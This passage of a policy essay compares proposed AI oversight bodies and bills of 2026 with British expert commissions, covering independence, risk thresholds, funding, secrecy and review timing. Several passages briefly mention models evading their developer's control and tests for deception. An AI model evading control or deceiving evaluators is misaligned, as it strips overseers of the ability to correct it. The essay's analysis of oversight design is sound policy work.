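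Experts also make value choices, sometimes without noticing. In 2010 Nutt and two colleagues scored twenty drugs on sixteen types of harm, and alcohol came top with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and cannabis with 20. Alcohol scored 46 for harm to other people and 26 for harm to users, while heroin scored 21 and 34. Anyone who thinks drug laws should mainly protect users from themselves would therefore put heroin above alcohol, and pharmacology can't prove them wrong. A minister is entitled to make that choice. But cannabis's total of 20 is lower than alcohol's score for either kind of harm, so reweighting the two would not have rebutted what Nutt said about cannabis.

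Voters may also approve a bad decision. *Trump v. Cook* recounts how, in 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank, and then easily won re-election. The opinion puts much of the blame for later financial panics on Jackson's campaign against the bank, and Congress did not create another central bank for about eighty years. Jackson still had every right to use his veto, which would mean little if politicians could use it only when the experts agreed with them.

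Trump's defenders argue more broadly that officials who wield the government's power should answer to the president voters elected. That argument has some force for interest rates, which affect everybody. But Congress is elected too, and it chose to protect the Fed's governors. A president who disagrees can ask Congress to change the law, as Germany's government did with the minimum wage.

A government can defend changing the goal as a matter of values, but that defence is much weaker if it keeps the goal and replaces the people who report the facts. If Kennedy had said that he would accept more cases of hepatitis B in return for fewer injections, parents could have judged the trade-off for themselves. He could instead present the same policy as scientific advice by changing the committee. He was entitled to worry about conflicts of interest, but he could have addressed them by strengthening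 the disclosure rules and filling seats as they became vacant.

Ministers responsible for AI would be tempted to do what Kennedy did, because appointing experts who estimate a low risk is much easier than announcing that the country will accept a higher risk.

### Routes open against an AI commission

Parliament could always override a British AI commission by passing a law, and it should have that power. Preferably, it would use the law to change the limit on risk rather than to set a test score.

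A British commission should worry most about the NICE route. Most leading developers are American, and the US government could ask for looser thresholds in return for lower tariffs or a supply of advanced chips. A minister could leave the limit on risk unchanged but issue an instruction to judge models by the experts' central estimate instead of the top of their range. That could be enough to let a model through, and few voters would notice. The law could require the minister to send any such instruction to Parliament with a list of the models it would affect.

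Replacing members would take longer if the law limited dismissal and staggered the terms. Suppose nine members serve nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year. A government that lasts five years would appoint five of them, a majority. Under the voting rule suggested earlier, loosening a threshold would take seven votes, so those five could not do it alone. But they could block the renewal of an expiring threshold, because renewal takes five votes and the other members would have only four. The temporary limit that follows would therefore have to be at least as strict as the old threshold. Terms of twelve years would keep a five-year government to about four appointments, but an AI expert appointed in 2027 might not be much use by 2039. A better option is probably to let scientific academies and professional bodies nominate some members, as unions and employers do in Germany.

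American law makes this harder. On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the exception for the Fed rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI commission would have no such tradition. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the chief justice accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Fed. Congress might still be able to protect a purely advisory body that reported to it. The LPC's pattern of public advice may therefore be easier to defend in American courts than the MPC's binding votes.

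AI experts would be particularly vulnerable to personal threats, because many have worked for developers, owned shares in them or taken their research money. An opponent could search that history for a pretext to remove a member, as Trump's officials did with Cook's mortgages. If members disclosed these ties fully before appointment, opponents would have less to find. The law could also require a judge or an independent panel to rule on later accusations, and keep the member in place until the ruling.

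An outspoken chair could still be dismissed, as Nutt was. If every member published a vote and the reasons for it, a minister who dismissed one of them would at least be unable to hide the disagreement. Members would also need a clear right to explain their conclusions in public, even when the government has just rejected them. Johnson's complaint about campaigning had some merit, since ministers are less likely to trust an adviser who keeps attacking their policy. But a commission that estimates a model's risk has to be free to say that a minister's decision increased that risk.

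## The AI bodies now proposed, compared part by part

In June 2026 the US administration restricted particular AI models, deciding case by case rather than through a standing body. An executive order that month also set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. By December the administration's approach amounted to approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House group called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

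Officials who judge one model at a time can act quickly and don't need a definition of danger that fits every future model. But developers can't predict what would get their next model restricted, so they have less reason to prepare safeguards early. Outsiders also can't check whether equally capable models from different companies were treated the same. Judging models this way is a bit like a minister setting a separate minimum wage for each employer. Most proposals made since June would replace this approach with general rules.

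### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. According to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

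Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes two thresholds. A model counts as "Frontier-class" if it scores above certain levels on a set of benchmarks, which the body would choose and regularly update. Like a compute threshold, this only identifies the models that need a closer look. Those models then go through tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. The danger threshold is the point at which a model fails these tests, and the body would set it. Under the plan, Congress sets no limit on risk, so the body would have goal independence, which the MPC has never had.

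The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

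### The FRONTIER Act

In the same month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill uses California's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage. It also adds a test of how much risk is acceptable, which California left out. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

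That test could be very permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion a year in benefits but adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the model could pass, although few legislators would want to defend that risk publicly. Part of the benefits would also go to the developer and its customers, while the disaster could harm anyone.

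Each large developer, rather than anyone in government, would turn this test into capability thresholds and write them into a published framework, as it does under Californian law. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the safeguards were adequate. Each verifier would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could measure the same ability differently.

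A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier would therefore risk much less by being careless than by being dishonest.

Officials could raise, but not lower, the figures that decide which models and developers the bill covers: the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, and the minimum levels of revenue and AI spending. As algorithms improve, officials might well need to lower the operations figure. Officials would have to review all the figures at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

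The commerce secretary could still stop a model in an emergency. On a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. That would leave at least five days of a 45-day suspension to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and which the secretary could renew with a new finding each time. Anybody who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

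The bill would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. Case-by-case limits like those of June 2026 would then need written reasons, an expiry date and notice to Congress within three days.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the system. The senior official in charge appears in the bill's list of definitions, as someone the commerce secretary appoints. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards.

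Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who has not formally backed the new version. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Licences, government evaluators and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. The main bills before Congress in December are much closer to the coalition's position than the September draft was.

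Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under its licensing system, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would test the models, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. These limits would resemble the proposed speed threshold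 for automated AI research, except that the government could enforce them.

Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale in California's definition. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

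An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. A large part of the problem is the word "imminent". If criminals would need a year to turn a model's advice into a working biological weapon, a company's lawyers could argue that the risk wasn't imminent on the day of release, when blocking the model would do the most good. The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted in July. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wanted an agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block releases from its first day.

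### Brussels, London and the United Nations

The European Commission can already change the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act. This kind of secondary law takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission on which models pose systemic risk. The panel can also formally alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, which the Commission can then bring under the same rules.

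This is probably the closest existing arrangement to the Low Pay Commission, with outside experts advising politicians who can reject their advice. But the panel also covers many other questions, and it has no duty to recommend a figure each year. The Low Pay Commission makes its recommendation every autumn, whether or not ministers want it. A similar duty in Europe would have made it harder to leave the 2023 figure unchanged.

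Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models and studies their risks. Developers give it access by agreement, and it sets no thresholds. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, so it can't set thresholds either.

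### Who would control the threshold

The table also includes the thresholds OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves. A dash means Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills doesn't cover the point. Congress could replace any of the American schemes with a new law, so the last column gives only the quicker routes.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who sits | Who pays | Access to models | Does the number bind? | Who can override |
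|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks | The company | Company staff and executives | The company | Full | By the company's promise; New York can seek penalties from 2027 | The company, by rewriting it |
| Frontier AI Standards Body | The body itself | Technical experts and open-source representatives, among others | Mostly industry | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | Later, as a condition of US deployment | The federal agency overseeing it |
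| FRONTIER Act, July | Congress: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce officials and private verifiers | Developers hire the verifiers | Guaranteed to verifiers of the largest developers | Developers must follow their own frameworks | Commerce secretary in an emergency, subject to the courts |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator and private verifiers | — | Through verifiers | No federal standard, but the government can block dangerous models | — |
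| MONITOR Act | — | New Commerce regulator and private verifiers | — | Before release | Yes, through licences | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | — | Before internal or external use | Yes | Commerce secretary, by blocking a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress: no imminent catastrophe | Registered private evaluators | Developers may pay | Periodic evaluations | Only if the risk is imminent | Commerce Department |
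| European Commission | EU law | Officials, advised by up to 60 experts | EU budget | The Commission can demand it | Yes; it triggers legal duties | Parliament or governments can veto a change |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Officials and researchers | Taxpayers | By agreement | It sets none | Not applicable |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | 40 experts | The UN and donors | None of its own | It sets none | Not applicable |

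The American bills give independence mainly to the people who test models. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, holds the power to block a release. If a large American developer reaches a threshold unprepared just before a release, the secretary will feel the same pressure that led governments to take control of interest rates away from politicians. An independent verifier can make it more embarrassing for the secretary to give in, but can't prevent the secretary from doing so.

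Most of the proposals also set no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the limit would vary with a model's benefits. Under Hassabis's plan, it would depend on the board, and under Anthropic's draft, on what an official considered imminent. The SAFE draft at least puts the government in charge of the standards, but officials would still need to know what level of risk those standards were meant to achieve.

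Access differs almost as much as legal power. Evaluators who work inside a company can see a model months before release, whereas a body that relies on voluntary submissions sees only what companies send it. Britain's institute has experienced testers but no threshold to test against, while most of the proposals have the opposite problem. The institute could prepare the evidence for an AI commission and leave the decision to independent members, as the Bank of England's staff do for the MPC.

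### Money from the companies

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make the most detailed criticism of the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and overly generous ratings helped destroy public trust. FINRA tries to guard against industry influence by having more public governors than industry ones. But the public governors may also have conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities can drift towards the industry's.

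The comparison with rating agencies fits the FRONTIER Act better than it fits Hassabis's body. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another, so a strict agency lost business. The Act would create a similar market, because each developer would choose its own verifier. Hassabis's body would have no competitors to lose business to, but while its tests were voluntary, a dissatisfied developer could stop sending it models or money.

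Industry funding is less risky if the payer can't withhold it. British banks above a certain size pay a compulsory levy that funds the Bank of England's monetary policy work, and few people think this gives them control over Bank Rate. Congress could likewise impose a levy on frontier developers and have the regulator, rather than the developer, assign the verifier. Government funding is also risky, because a minister who dislikes a commission's thresholds can cut its budget.

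Nguyen and colleagues would fund each task differently. Only non-industry money would pay for defining what counts as safe, and companies would help to pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. This seems workable because defining what counts as safe is by far the cheapest task. The Low Pay Commission decided the minimum wage on £827,000 a year, using surveys that other agencies paid for. A small publicly funded commission could choose AI thresholds while companies bore most of the cost of testing against them.

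Their other main condition is that companies promise money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models. A company could then shut the testers out only by publicly breaking the whole agreement.

Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown. An agreement among leading companies to hold back new products is usually called a cartel. There may be good safety reasons for a slowdown, but it could also protect the companies' existing products from competition. A public body should make that decision after hearing evidence from the companies.

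### Secret findings

A body that tests frontier models might discover a new way to attack a power grid, whereas brokerage inspections rarely produce information that a foreign intelligence service would want. The body's access to every leading developer's unreleased models would also make it an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues worry that too much secrecy could turn it into an outpost of the intelligence agencies, but also that too little contact with those agencies could leave dangerous abilities unexamined.

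Secrecy also makes it harder to justify deferring to an AI commission. The MPC can publish its reasons because nobody can use an inflation forecast to cause harm. If an AI commission said only that a model had failed a classified test, voters could not tell whether it had judged the model carefully or was favouring a rival company.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting three levels of disclosure before there are any secret findings. The public would see an overall rating, the developer would receive confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see details of the most dangerous abilities. This could work with published votes. For example, members might report a seven-to-two vote to place a model above the cyber threshold and describe the kind of system it broke into, without explaining how. A parliamentary committee with clearance could check some of the secret evidence.

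The July FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this. Developers would publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports, and officials could challenge a redaction that hid too much. The commerce secretary would have to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order, but a model could be suspended for 45 days before the public had any right to know.

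### Self-regulation that turns into state control

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about nearly the opposite, that a private AI regulator would gradually become a government agency. It bases this on FINRA's history. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves under the SEC's supervision. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But the exchanges missed problems, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules. Private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the federal government increasingly told them how to do it.

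American constitutional law also prevents Congress from handing coercive power to a private organisation without public supervision. In a recent case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, an appeal court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that blocked a model worth billions would face the same challenge. If it had to wait for an agency's approval each time, it would lose much of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

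Cato therefore proposes several smaller bodies instead of one. A private cybersecurity evaluator might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the health department. Private bodies would develop tests, while decisions to block a model would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after a quick independent review. A single public body, CAISI, would still set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard of testing. Cato is generally suspicious of regulators, but it thinks those should be the same for everyone.

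Cato's proposal sensibly separates private testing from public coercion. Its use of separate bodies for different risks is less convincing, because a frontier model is one product with many abilities. A model could narrowly pass both the cyber and the biological tests and still pose too much risk in total, and no existing agency specialises in models that evade human control. Developers might also look for the most lenient evaluator, as Cato admits.

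State control isn't always a failure of the original design, either. The Cato article accepts that some of the SEC's expansion was justified. Hassabis wants his body's tests to become compulsory once they work, and Britain's vaccine committee gained binding powers after ministers had spent years accepting its advice. The danger is that a body acquires such powers informally, without deadlines or appeals. A law could prevent that by stating in advance when the tests become binding and who hears a developer's complaint.

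### Reviews that take longer than a model's lead

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview came out 134 days apart. A 30-day review would take up about 22 per cent of that gap, and a 90-day review about 67 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the capability index used earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic's models would improve by about 3.6 points during a 30-day delay and 10.8 points during a 90-day delay.

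These figures overstate the delay if the reviewers work alongside the company's own safety team, because the company would need some of that time anyway. They understate it if the reviewers have too many models to test. Suppose six developers each release a model every 60 days. The body would be testing three models at any time with 30-day reviews (6 × 30 ÷ 60) and nine with 90-day reviews, so the longer reviews would require three times the staff and computing power, or developers would have to queue.

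Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but much less likely to be enough to discover an unexpected ability or to run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Reviewers could start during training and allow more time for models that do something new. A minor update could pass review in days.

What happens when a review runs late matters as much as how long the review is meant to take. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays every developer. If models could instead go on sale automatically after 30 days, a slow regulator would let dangerous ones through, and developers might submit their most complicated models in the busiest weeks. Cato suggests fixed deadlines, with provisional approval while a company corrects minor faults. For a model near a threshold,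 provisional approval could be limited to vetted users, and publishing the weights should always wait for a full decision.

A threshold can also change too slowly. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, about four times the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Hassabis's proposed body would update its tests every quarter, at least at first. Congress doesn't need to move that quickly if it sets the risk limit in law and lets a commission change the tests.

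A more basic weakness of reviews before release is that companies use their models internally first. By the time a model reached Hassabis's body, its developer might have spent months using it to write code or do AI research. The coalition that wrote to the Senate complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The July FRONTIER Act would require a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, and the SAFE draft would require tests before internal use.

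Testing every internal version would be impractical because a company may produce many in a month. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, since a test result describes one model on one date. Their approach would suit internal use, but good processes can still produce a dangerous model. A commission would probably need both monitoring and testing, with continuous access to the company's own results and a full test whenever those results approached a threshold.

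### Thresholds that stop at the border

An AI commission would depend more on other countries than the two British commissions do. British workers get the British minimum wage even if France raises its own more slowly, and the MPC can set Bank Rate without persuading the Federal Reserve to do the same. An AI threshold protects people only from the models it covers, so a British hospital could still be attacked with a model that cannot legally be sold in Britain.

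Hassabis's rules would apply to frontier models from any country before their deployment in the United States, whether or not their weights were public. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would therefore have a strong reason to take part, but the rules would do little about a foreign developer that published its weights online. An order from Washington might stop American companies from offering the model, but criminals could download a copy elsewhere. This is a practical concern. The newsletter that carried *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026), which discussed the plan, also covered the surprise caused by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and President Xi's continued support for open AI.

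The FRONTIER Act's financial conditions add another gap. A foreign laboratory with revenue below $5 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however capable its model was, and neither would a new American company with plenty of investors but few customers.

The value of a national threshold depends on how far the country's models are ahead of foreign ones and on what defenders do with that lead. Holding back a domestic model may achieve little if an equally capable foreign one is already available. But if the foreign model is six months behind, software makers could use that time to find and fix flaws in their products with the restricted model, so that the foreign model would be less dangerous when it arrived.

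Countries with few leading developers have less influence, because a company can respond to a strict threshold by keeping its product out of the country. Meta, for example, withheld new Llama models from the EU in 2024, complaining that regulation was unpredictable. The EU market is large enough to make this expensive, but Britain's is not, so a British commission would have more effect if its thresholds matched those of a bigger market.

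An American body would struggle to set standards that every country adopts. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body funded by American companies. Their proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Governments have copied radiation limits from a private body for decades, but that body draws its members from many countries and has no products to protect. Seats for allies would help, though they wouldn't reassure China.

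The same question arises on a smaller scale with American states. The heads of all three leading laboratories wanted national rules rather than a different set in each state, according to Axios, and the first FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on disclosure, audits and incident reports. A single threshold is cheaper for companies to follow, but a weak decision in Washington would then apply everywhere, and California could not keep a stricter rule. Leaving stronger state laws in force, as the December bills do, seems better until a federal body has shown that it can do the job.

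Countries could cooperate on tests before they agree on limits. Britain and the United States might accept results from each other's laboratories, while each government decided for itself how much risk to tolerate. Developers would go through one set of tests instead of several. The governments would have to trust each other with secret findings, which would probably limit the arrangement to close allies at first. The UN panel could still give other countries a common account of the evidence.

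A national commission should also state how much it can achieve alone. It could publish two estimates of the risk with each threshold, one assuming foreign developers follow it and one assuming they don't. If the threshold barely reduced the risk in the second case, ministers might do more good by paying for better defences, such as repairs to old hospital software, than by holding back a domestic model.
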